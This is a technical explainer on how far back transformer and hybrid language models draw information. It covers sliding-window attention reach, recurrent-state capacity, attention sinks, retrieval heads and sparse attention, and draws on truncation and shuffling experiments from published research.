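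Residual connections keep the influence near the current token. Xiao treats each layer as a weighted average of a position's own state and what it reads from the window:

h(l) = α × h(l − 1) + (1 − α) × (window average of h(l − 1))

Here α is the share that a position keeps, which Xiao puts between 0.9 and 0.99. Each hop to an earlier window multiplies the influence by 1 − α, so influence from distance d should be at most a constant times (1 − α)^(d/W). If influence below 1 per cent is ignored, the range is 1.5 windows for α = 0.95 and 2 windows for α = 0.9. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula. *Stacking SWA Notes* points out that the cut-off is a choice. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent extends the range at α = 0.95 to 2.3 windows.

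### Counting the paths

The formula reduces the influence with each hop but leaves out how many ways there are to make the hops. Suppose each of 32 layers keeps 95 per cent of a position's own state and takes 5 per cent from the window. The influence along any one five-hop route then includes a factor of 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. But the hops can happen at any five of the 32 layers, which gives 201,376 routes. Together, these routes carry about 1.6 per cent of the influence.

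The number of hops follows a binomial distribution with 32 trials and a probability of 0.05, so the mean is 1.6. The wiring allows influence to reach back 32 windows, but getting more than four windows back takes at least five hops, and only 2.0 per cent of the influence takes that many. The share from beyond four windows is therefore at most 2.0 per cent, and it is lower in practice because most hops are shorter than a full window. If attention is even across the window, the share is about 0.07 per cent.

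The result depends heavily on the assumed 95 per cent:

| Share each layer keeps | Mean number of hops in 32 layers | Most that can come from beyond four windows |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.002% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 2% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 21% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 80% |

Depth also matters, contrary to Xiao's conclusion. With 64 layers and the same 5 per cent, the mean number of hops doubles to 3.2 and the limit rises to 22 per cent. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes the effective range as growing more slowly than depth. In this model, that happens only if the share taken from the window falls as layers are added. If the share halves to 2.5 per cent at 64 layers, the mean stays at 1.6 and the limit at about 2 per cent. Something like this may happen in practice, because the residual stream accumulates every layer's output, so each addition may be a smaller part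 of the total.

Real attention is also selective. A head can put nearly all its weight on one token at the far edge of the window, and later layers can amplify a faint signal. But information moves only upwards through the layers, so anything a network computes at layer 20 of 32 has only twelve layers left to travel through. *CItruS* (2024) suggests that some information about a token may therefore disappear after a few windows, since models appear to process particular kinds of information in particular layers.

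### Measured ranges

Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, used gradients to measure the effective receptive field. They defined it as the number of tokens, counting back from the latest, needed to account for 99 per cent of the total gradient size. Their models had 12 layers and were trained on passages of 512 tokens.

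With a window of 100 tokens, the last 512 tokens held more than 99 per cent of the gradient, although the L × W formula gives 1,200. Windows of 120, 160 and 320 tokens had effective fields of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens, or about five to six times the window length. However, Chi and colleagues measured these fields on 2,048-token passages, where the three models no longer worked properly. For the model with the 160-token window, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.4 on 512 tokens to 67 on 1,024 tokens or more. When they trained that model on 1,024-token passages, long enough to cover its effective field, its perplexity stayed at 6.2.

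Chi and colleagues mainly studied ALiBi, which replaces the hard edge of a window with a penalty on attention scores, so every earlier token stays within reach. The penalty grows with distance, steeply in some heads and gently in others. With slopes eight times steeper than the standard ones, the effective field was 768 tokens. The other slope settings they plotted needed 2,048 tokens, the full length of the test, to reach 99 per cent. With a threshold that high, a field can look wide even when distant tokens contribute little.

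How much of its reachable input a network uses depends on the data as well as the architecture. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) applied the same measure to one architecture on two kinds of task. The gradient was spread over the whole input on formal problems where every bit of the input affects the answer, but on ordinary text it was concentrated in a recent stretch, much like the windows that other designers set by hand.

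Retrieval tests show whether a model can still use distant information. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) applied sliding attention windows to Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model trained with full attention. They kept the first four tokens visible because performance collapses without them. In three versions of the task, the model had to find one item hidden in a longer text. With full attention, it almost always succeeded. With a 512-token window, it succeeded in 69 to 90 per cent of trials on texts of about 1,000 tokens and 19 to 23 per cent on texts of about 4,000.

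These scores give a rough estimate of how far back the model can find information. If the hidden item is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, and the model finds everything within a certain distance and nothing beyond it, that distance is the success rate times the length of the text. This gives 1.3 to 2.6 windows when the window is 512 tokens, close to Xiao's estimate, and 1.6 to 6.6 windows when it is 128 tokens. Both are far below the 32 windows in reach, but this model never had to pass information between windows during training.

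DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models can recover a fact after it has left the window. They gave five models a short code, followed it with filler text, and kept only the 512 most recent positions in the KV cache. The models then chose the code from four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. As a control, they discarded the cache and recomputed the last 512 tokens, which removes any trace of earlier text. Accuracy in the control was close to chance once the code had left the window.

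With the cache kept, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 32 per cent just after the code's own keys and values had become inaccessible, Qwen2.5 3B 47, Llama 3.1 8B 82, Mistral 7B 97 and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, 100. Later tokens must have carried the information for the correct answers, since the models could no longer access the code itself.

In a harder version of the test, the text said that the code would follow a certain marker, which appeared at least 512 tokens of filler later. The model then had to recall the code from 32 to 256 tokens beyond the edge of the cache. Muse Glimmer averaged 63 per cent and Mistral 7B 40 per cent, while the other three models stayed near chance. Muse Glimmer and Mistral 7B both have sliding windows in their published designs, which suggests that training with windows teaches a model to relay information. However, they also differ from the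 other models in many other ways, and DeLise and Cromelin call for a comparison of matched models.

The experiment shows that trained models do use the relay, but the relay may work only over a short range. Even at the largest distance tested, the code was only 1.5 windows from the end of the text, and the announcement about 3.5. Mistral 7B's reach with this cache is 32 × 511, or 16,352 tokens, so the experiment covered only the nearest part of it.

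### Mixing windows with other layers

Most recent designs don't rely on stacked windows alone. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes several open-weight models with context windows of 256,000 tokens. Gemma 4 31B alternates layers that have 1,024-token windows with full-attention layers. Step 3.7 Flash has three layers with 512-token windows for every full-attention layer. Qwen 3.6 27B uses the same three-to-one ratio, but with Gated DeltaNet layers in place of the windowed ones. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design that summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache.

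Windowed attention mainly saves memory and computation. When three of every four layers use 512-token windows, only the fourth has to store keys and values for the whole text. At 256,000 tokens, the KV cache is about a quarter of the size it would be with full attention in every layer.

A single full-attention layer extends a model's reach to the entire context because it can read any earlier position directly, so the L × W formula doesn't limit models that have one. But long-distance information has to pass through fewer layers, and Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* that it mostly goes through the full-attention ones. They trained small models in which full attention alternated with either windows or recurrent layers. After training, they limited one type of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention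 layers made prediction on long documents sharply worse. Limiting the other layers changed little, even when they were recurrent layers, whose reach is in principle unlimited.

They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal state to identify a fact hidden earlier in the text. Its accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network. The models had about 100 million parameters, excluding the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, so the layers' roles may differ in a much larger hybrid.

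Recurrent layers carry more information across a long text when the attention windows used alongside them are short. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models that alternated sliding-window attention with xLSTM, a recurrent layer, and had no full attention. With windows of 128 to 512 tokens, the models recalled a single hidden item about 30 per cent of the time from texts of 131,000 tokens, eight times the length they had trained on. With a window of 2,048 tokens, recall at that length was close to zero.

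The larger window covered most of what the model needed during training, so the recurrent layers learned little about carrying information further. In recall tests, this model performed much like one made only of 2,048-token windows. Qiao and colleagues found similarly that full attention in their hybrids took longer to learn long-range retrieval when the windows were large. Cabannes and colleagues largely solved the problem by switching the window size at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens during training. The resulting model had good long-range recall and kept the larger window's advantage on short texts.

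### What a recurrent state can carry

A recurrent layer doesn't lose information simply because a token is far away, but it has limited room. In its simplest form, linear attention, the state S is a square grid of numbers. Each token adds the product of its value v and its key k:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + v kᵀ

Multiplying S by a later token's query q returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches q. If the keys have unit length and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to one key returns exactly the value stored with it. But a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such keys. With more, some keys must overlap, so reading one value also returns parts of others. A 128 × 128 state holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in one attention head.

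Gated DeltaNet manages the space by erasing before it writes. In the form that Qiao and colleagues give, with g for the share of the old state that it keeps and b for the strength of the update, the rule is

S(t) = g S(t − 1)(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. With a unit-length key and b = 1, the term in brackets removes whatever the state held under k, and the last term stores v in its place. Each token rewrites the state along only one direction. *LT2* (2026) shows that running such a layer T times per token can change up to T directions, though if the keys are identical the extra runs add nothing.

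The decay g determines how long the rest survives. At a constant 0.99, half of a stored value is gone after 69 tokens, and at 0.999 after 693. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) describes linear attention with decay as a window with a soft edge, and reports that the decay made responses more local in an image of 4,096 patches. In Gated DeltaNet, g depends on the current token, so a trained model can hold it near 1 when the stored information is worth keeping.

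How far information travels in practice varies widely between designs. According to *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022), LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, struggle to carry information more than a few hundred tokens, although in theory their reach is unlimited. The paper's own model, which combines recurrence with sliding windows, sometimes made accurate predictions using information from more than 60,000 tokens back.

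A model built only from windowed-attention and recurrent layers must store everything it keeps from earlier text in its window caches and recurrent states. Their fixed size limits how much information from that text can affect the next token, however the model is trained, but not how far back the information can come from. Adding even one full-attention layer removes this limit, because its cache grows with the text.

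## Where full attention puts its weight

Full attention puts every earlier position within direct reach, but how much a head takes from each one depends on its attention weights. For each position j, an attention head computes a score s(j), which is the dot product of the current token's query and the key at position j, scaled by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

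w(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n))]

The head's output is the sum of the values v(j), each multiplied by its weight w(j). The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every visible position gets some weight, however low its score. The causal mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

Attention weights in trained models are very uneven. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put their weight as the model processed 2,048-token passages from novels.

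| Position | Share of all attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attention sinks, such as the first token | 60% |
| The current token and the 64 before it | 21% |
| Content words further back | 7% |
| Commas, articles and similar tokens further back | 7% |
| Earlier repeats of the current words, and structural marks such as sentence starts | 5% |

Oskin counted as sinks the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any other position that took more than 5 per cent of the weight. So the first row may include some positions that heads attended to for their content. Even so, only a small part of the weight went to the content of distant text.

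### Dilution in long texts

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If one token scores higher than all the others by a margin of δ, and the others are equal, its weight is

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

With a fixed margin, this weight shrinks roughly as 1/n once the text is long enough. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention must eventually disperse this way in every head of a standard transformer with full attention. A model's finite vocabulary keeps its scores within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n.

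How soon this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues ran a small model, Gemma 2B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread of scores in each head. The average was 5.69 and the largest 14.78. The formula then gives the most weight that a single token could receive at different lengths, if the spread stayed the same:

| Tokens in the text | Average head (δ = 5.69) | Sharpest head (δ = 14.78) |
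|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 128,000 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% |

An average head can't give most of its weight to one token in a text of more than about 300 tokens, but the sharpest head still can in a text of a million. In the larger Gemma 7B, the greatest spread was 32.74, enough to do so with more than a hundred trillion tokens. The theorem therefore puts no practical limit on the sharpest heads at the lengths models handle today. But real weights are lower than those in the table, because many tokens usually score well above the minimum.

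For one token to keep half the weight, its margin must be about ln(n), or 8.3 for 4,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists this logarithmic growth among the reasons usable context grows more slowly than the context window. But each doubling of the text raises the required margin by only 0.69, and training on longer texts may well provide that increase.

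Without such training, accuracy can fall quickly as inputs grow. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time on sets of 16, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax during the test raised the last figure only to 14.0 per cent. In large sets, the wrong item also sometimes had the highest score, and sharper weights don't correct that.

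### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't switch off by giving every position zero weight. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that heads instead put large weights on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, and named these positions attention sinks. The first tokens suit this role because every later token can attend to them.

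Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with room for only 1,024 tokens in the KV cache. When they kept the 1,024 most recent tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158, so its predictions were useless. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40, and it rose only to 5.60 when they replaced the first four with line breaks. The model needed tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues had to keep the first four tokens visible in their sliding-window tests for this reason.

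The softmax formula helps to explain the collapse. Removing a token with attention weight w multiplies every other token's weight by 1/(1 − w). If the sink holds 80 per cent of the weight, removing it makes the head add five times as much from every other token to the residual stream.

While the sink is present, it contributes little. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. The key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Because the value is so short, a head that puts most of its weight on this token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe such a head in Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe,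 and to the first token otherwise.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep a model from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) relates this to a long-standing problem in graph neural networks, where nodes that repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours become hard to tell apart. To test whether sinks limit mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on Gemma 7B's internal states. The change altered the other positions much more without the special token that normally starts the text.

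If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Both predictions held. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that put an average of at least 80 per cent of their weight on the first token rose from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Among models of about 120 million parameters, those trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence, because a larger model may simply have more specialised heads that are not needed at most tokens.

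### Different texts with nearly identical states

Averaging can also erase the difference between two prompts. For example, one prompt might be a long row of 1s, and the other the same row with an extra 1 at the end. If a head averages over n tokens, the extra 1 changes the result by roughly 1/n at most. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that the final states for two such prompts become arbitrarily close as the row grows, provided information about position fades with distance. Computers store these states with limited precision, so beyond some length the model can't distinguish the prompts.

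In Gemma 7B, the difference was close to rounding error after about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct. This kind of collapse should be less common in ordinary prose, which is far less repetitive.

The same paper also analyses how position affects a token's possible influence. In each layer, information can stay where it is or move to any later position. For a token d positions before the last one, the number of paths to the final prediction through L layers is the binomial coefficient

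C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

With three layers and five tokens, the first token has 15 paths, the second 10, the third 6, the fourth 3 and the last 1. Barbero and colleagues proved that a token's influence is at most a constant times the sum over its paths, with each path weighted by the attention along it. They call the loss of sensitivity to some tokens over-squashing. To simplify the proof, they treat the attention weights as independent of the input.

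More paths allow more influence but don't guarantee it. Trained models usually give recent tokens more attention, which can outweigh the early tokens' advantage. But the asymmetry does appear in a simple copying test with Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model. Each row of digits was all ones except for a zero at the start or the end, and the model had to report the digit in that position. Reporting the last digit was much harder, and the model began to answer "one" when the row was only about 300 digits long. A hint to check carefully helped a good deal, so the zero could still affect the answer under a different prompt.

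### Distances that are rare in training

Many language models represent position with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Training covers short distances far more often than long ones. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs are one position apart, while only one pair is 2,047 apart. Distances of 1,536 or more make up about 6 per cent of all pairs. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a share below 5 per cent in SlimPajama, a widely used training dataset that also contains many shorter documents.

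An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on this dataset, one on passages of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on passages of up to 4,096. They defined effective length as the longest text in which a model could reliably find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer passages needed 400 billion tokens of training to reach an effective length of about 1,400 tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. The difference largely disappeared when they counted how often each model had seen the relevant distance, as both reached 1,280 tokens after about 100 billion examples of that distance.

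They then changed the position numbers in existing models without any further training. Their method, STRING, replaces the rarely trained distances with smaller, more familiar ones. In a nine-token text, the distances from the last token back to each earlier one normally run

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

and the basic version of STRING changes them to

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0

A further adjustment keeps the nearest tokens at the smallest distances. At 128,000 tokens, STRING raised the average score on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, from 66.6 to 81.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 53.7 to 84.6 for Qwen2 72B.

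Since the weights stayed the same, these models already had the ability to use much of the distant text, but the rare distances interfered. A test on the unmodified models would have greatly underestimated what their weights could do. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 77.0 to 80.0, so rare distances don't explain the whole gap in every model.

### Heads that retrieve distant text

A small group of attention heads does much of the copying of facts from distant text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if it put its largest weight on that token in the hidden sentence while the model was writing the same token in its answer. A head that copies nine of the hidden sentence's ten tokens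 has a retrieval score of 0.9.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 of these trials on each of several models from four families. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads averaged a score above 0.1, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Models fine-tuned from the same base model had largely the same retrieval heads, so most of their retrieval ability came from the base model's training.

Disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5 per cent of the total, reduced the share of successful retrievals to below half in every model tested. Disabling 50 random heads had much less effect. With only some retrieval heads disabled, a model often recovered part of the sentence. When retrieval failed completely and the model made up an answer, these heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual sink.

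Retrieval heads also matter for written reasoning. Disabling them in a version of Mistral-7B had little effect when the model answered questions directly, but sharply reduced its performance when it used a chain of thought. Chain-of-thought reasoning requires the model to refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps, and without these heads it often missed important details.

The retrieval score, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) also uses, detects only literal copying. A head that carries the meaning of a distant sentence without copying its words would score zero. Oskin's count suggests that such heads could be common. Leaving sinks aside, 490 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads gave more weight to distant content words than to any other category. But the heads whose attention best predicted the next word did so by copying what had followed the current word earlier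 in the text. Oskin selected the 16 heads best at reading distant text using each half of the novels separately, and 13 of the 16 were the same both times.

### Reading only a selected part

If only a few distant tokens matter at each step, a model should be able to skip the rest. Sparse attention does this by selecting which positions to read. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a learned version in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025). A small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones, which is 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well on benchmarks as the full-attention model it was built on.

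Oskin achieved something similar without retraining. The system keeps the latest 8,192 tokens and adds 16,384 tokens from earlier passages that share unusual words with the question. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.8 with this selection and 69.9 with full attention. With only the recent tokens, it scored 14.8, so the selected passages supplied most of what the tasks required.

At 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B scored 67.8 with the selection and 75.5 with full attention, even though the selection had room for about three-quarters of the text. The difference was especially large on questions that required combining two passages, where it answered 66 per cent correctly with the selection and 91 per cent with full attention. Llama-3.1-8B scored 92 per cent at 128,000 tokens with or without the selection. The loss therefore depends on whether the selection finds the right passages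 as well as on how many tokens it keeps.

Sparse attention doesn't necessarily reduce how much information a network can reach. DeepSeek's indexer scores every earlier token before choosing which ones to attend to, so any of them can be selected.

### Distant text as a bag of spans

Oskin's system works because the exact position of distant text matters little. Rotary encoding divides each key in Mistral-7B into 64 pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at a different rate. The fastest pair completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, but over a few thousand tokens they turn too many times to help much with matching, which then depends mostly on the slow pairs.

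When Oskin moved every key outside the recent window to the same position, Mistral-7B's prediction loss was 2.1863, compared with 2.1857 under full attention. The model found 14 of 16 hidden codes in both cases. In a larger test, it found a single hidden code in all 7,500 trials, across 25 ways of changing the positions within its trained range.

Oskin concludes that these models treat the distant part of the window as a bag of spans (short passages) whose order barely matters for finding them. The order of words within a span survives because the model stored it in the keys and values while the span was still recent. Some information about the order of the spans also survives. When all distant positions were made identical, the model still correctly identified which of two things the text had mentioned first in 75 per cent of 40 trials.

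Whether a model finds a distant passage depends heavily on the question's wording. A model can retrieve a passage about a cat if the question contains the word "cat", but usually can't if the question says "the pet". Oskin measured this in models with full attention over the whole text, by hiding codes in long texts alongside three similar decoys.

| Model | Description, about 1,000 tokens back | Description, far back | Exact word, far back |
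|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (far = 32,000 tokens) | 95% | 7% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (far = 128,000) | 89% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (far = 128,000) | 99% | 0% | 94% |

When the two smaller models first wrote out the missing word, naming the thing described in the question, their success rates rose from 11 to 69 per cent and from 16 to 75 per cent. A chain of thought can therefore help a model find text in its context window that it would otherwise miss. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at matching descriptions over long distances.

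### Do attention weights show influence?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that used a layer of attention to classify text and answer questions. The weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing individual words. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, so they argued that the original weights could hardly be the reason for it.

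Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one input at a time while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, which didn't show that a model could learn such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, and found this harder to do. When they passed the weights to a simpler model, the original weights were a better guide to the important words than the new ones. On some of the datasets, though, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention explained little there.

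The weak agreement with other measures also doesn't show which measure is wrong, because gradients and single deletions can both miss an input that matters, as they do in the toy network with two redundant inputs.

Kobayashi and colleagues raised a different objection in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Each position adds its value vector, multiplied by its weight, to a head's output, so both should count. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The sink adds a vector of length 0.09 and the other token adds one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an early transformer, where special separator tokens received large weights but contributed little. Attention sinks in newer models have small value vectors, which supports the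 same objection.

Including the length of the value improves the measure, but it's still imperfect. Two long vectors can cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds. A vector at one position can also contain information from earlier tokens, as in DeLise and Cromelin's tests. A sink affects the output mainly by taking weight away from other tokens, and the length of its own contribution doesn't measure that effect.

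Changing the internal states gives more direct evidence. Oskin replaced the values of distant tokens in an 8,000-token document while leaving the keys unchanged, so Mistral-7B could still find the tokens but read something different from them. Setting these values to zero raised its prediction loss from 1.92 to 2.74, and replacing them with codes for the wrong words raised it to between 4.7 and 5.0. The test used only one document, but it shows that distant text can have a large effect on predictions even when it receives a small share of the attention weight.

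## How much earlier text changes what language models predict and do

Attention weights are an indirect guide to what a language model uses. A more direct test is to cut, shuffle or replace the earlier text and measure how much worse the model predicts what comes next. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so a 0.01 rise in loss raises perplexity by about 1 per cent. In ordinary prose, text from more than a few thousand tokens back usually changes the average loss very little, though it can be decisive for predicting a particular token. Many tasks depend much more on distant text, and models often do worse on them as the input grows.

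### Cutting and shuffling distant text

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested how much earlier text is used by LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Perplexity came within about 1 per cent of its best value once the model had the last 150 tokens of news text or the last 250 of Wikipedia text. This put the model's effective context at about 200 tokens, and changing its size or training settings made no visible difference. The model needed only the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", but more than 200 to predict infrequent words.

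Word order mattered over an even shorter distance. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on the loss. Replacing the same stretch with unrelated text raised the loss, so the model still used information about which words appeared there.

Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, found a similar pattern over longer distances. They tested the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that accepts 8,192 tokens, on books published before 1919. Its perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. They then shuffled up to 6,000 of the most distant tokens, or replaced them with a passage from another book. Perplexity hardly changed as long as the latest 2,000 tokens stayed intact, and shuffling lowered it slightly.

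Distant text did help the model predict some tokens. About a tenth of the tokens in the sample had last appeared in the book more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the model's predictions of them kept improving as the context grew to the full 8,000 tokens. Predictions for novels and other continuous narratives improved with up to about 5,000 tokens of context, while those for magazines and textbooks stopped improving sooner.

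In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before the heading "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the model's loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, so the probability it gave that token fell by a factor of more than 20,000. Such an effect can be easy to miss in an average, because if one token in 10,000 depended this strongly on distant text, damaging that text would raise perplexity by only 0.1 per cent.

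More recent models keep predicting better as the context gets longer. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on six books from the same collection. For one of them, Yi-6B, the average loss fell from 2.105 with 2,000 tokens of context to 2.055 with 8,000 and 2.015 with 64,000. Perplexity fell by about 9 per cent overall, though each doubling of the context helped less than the one before.

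These small average gains combine many improved predictions with many worsened ones. When the context grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the three models predicted 40 to 45 per cent of tokens better and 35 to 42 per cent worse. The extra text therefore changed most predictions at least slightly, but improved only a little over half of those it changed. Predictions improved most for nouns and adjectives, and also tended to improve for tokens whose phrase recurred often in the added text. Hu and colleagues also found that longer contexts made the models more confident whether or not they were right, so part of the fall in loss may come from sharper probabilities rather than better information.

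### What a retrained model can use

Retraining a model on each kind of damaged text, as O'Connor and Andreas did, shows how much usable information the damage removes. They express it as a share of what the earlier text contributed:

share removed = (loss with damaged text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

Each loss comes from a model trained under that condition. A share of 0 means the damage did not raise the loss, and a share of 1 means it raised the loss as much as removing the text did.

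Researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia articles, damaged a stretch of 512 tokens, and measured how well the models predicted the next 512 tokens.

| Change to the 512 earlier tokens | Share removed, next 256 tokens | Share removed, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
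| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |

The last row tests whether earlier text helps mainly by indicating the topic. The substitute text comes from the same document and is usually about the same subject, but it was a poor replacement, so the model must have gained more from the original text than a general sense of the topic.

Grammatical words mattered little. Keeping only the nouns and verbs in the earlier text removed 13 per cent of its contribution to predicting the next 256 tokens. For the 256 tokens after those, keeping only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave better predictions than the intact text. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the reduced text gave the model less to overfit.

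The table also shows that word order carries usable information at distances where Khandelwal's LSTMs did not use it. But extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 per cent, so even the 84 per cent loss from shuffling all the words changes perplexity by just 3 or 4 per cent.

When O'Connor and Andreas deleted whole classes of words only at test time, predictions got considerably worse. Testing a model on altered text without retraining it can exaggerate how much it relied on the missing words, because the input is also unfamiliar. Such tests are more trustworthy when changing the text makes no difference, as with Sun's shuffled books, since unfamiliar input is unlikely to help a model.

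### The shortest sufficient context

*Short-Context Dominance* measures minimal context length, the shortest stretch of recent text that a model needs to predict the next token. A stretch counts as enough if the model ranks the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the second-ranked token.

The experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and six kinds of document, including news articles, government reports and book chapters. It kept only positions where the model, given the full text, predicted the next token correctly and with the required confidence. It then hid all but the last 32 tokens and lengthened the visible text step by step until the model succeeded again.

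In texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 per cent of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. Predictions that needed more text were rarer, and their frequency fell roughly as a power law with the length needed. The pattern held in eight languages and in mathematical, medical and programming text. It was slightly stronger when one model predicted chains of thought written by another. That result shows that most tokens in a chain of thought are easy to guess from the text just before them, but it doesn't show what the original model used when it wrote them.

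The 75 to 80 per cent figure covers only tokens that these models already predict correctly and with confidence, and such predictions probably need less context than average. If a token depends on a detail 5,000 tokens back and the model fails to use that detail, the model will probably get the token wrong, and the token is then not counted. Positions with several plausible continuations are also left out, because the model is seldom confident there.

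The criterion is also lenient, since only the top-ranked token has to match. A stricter version compares the probabilities of all the likely next tokens and requires them to be nearly the same with the short text as with the full one. For Llama 3 8B, far fewer positions passed:

| Text | Recent tokens allowed | Correct, confident prediction | Similar distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75% | 36% |
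| News articles | 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78% | 32% |

At most positions, text further back changed the probabilities by more than the threshold, even though it was rarely necessary for a confident, correct prediction. These changes can affect what a model writes, because language models usually choose each token at random according to these probabilities.

### Unneeded or unused

Distant text may have little effect because it rarely helps or because the model can't use it. Most truncation tests can't distinguish these explanations, since in both cases the results level off as the model is given more text.

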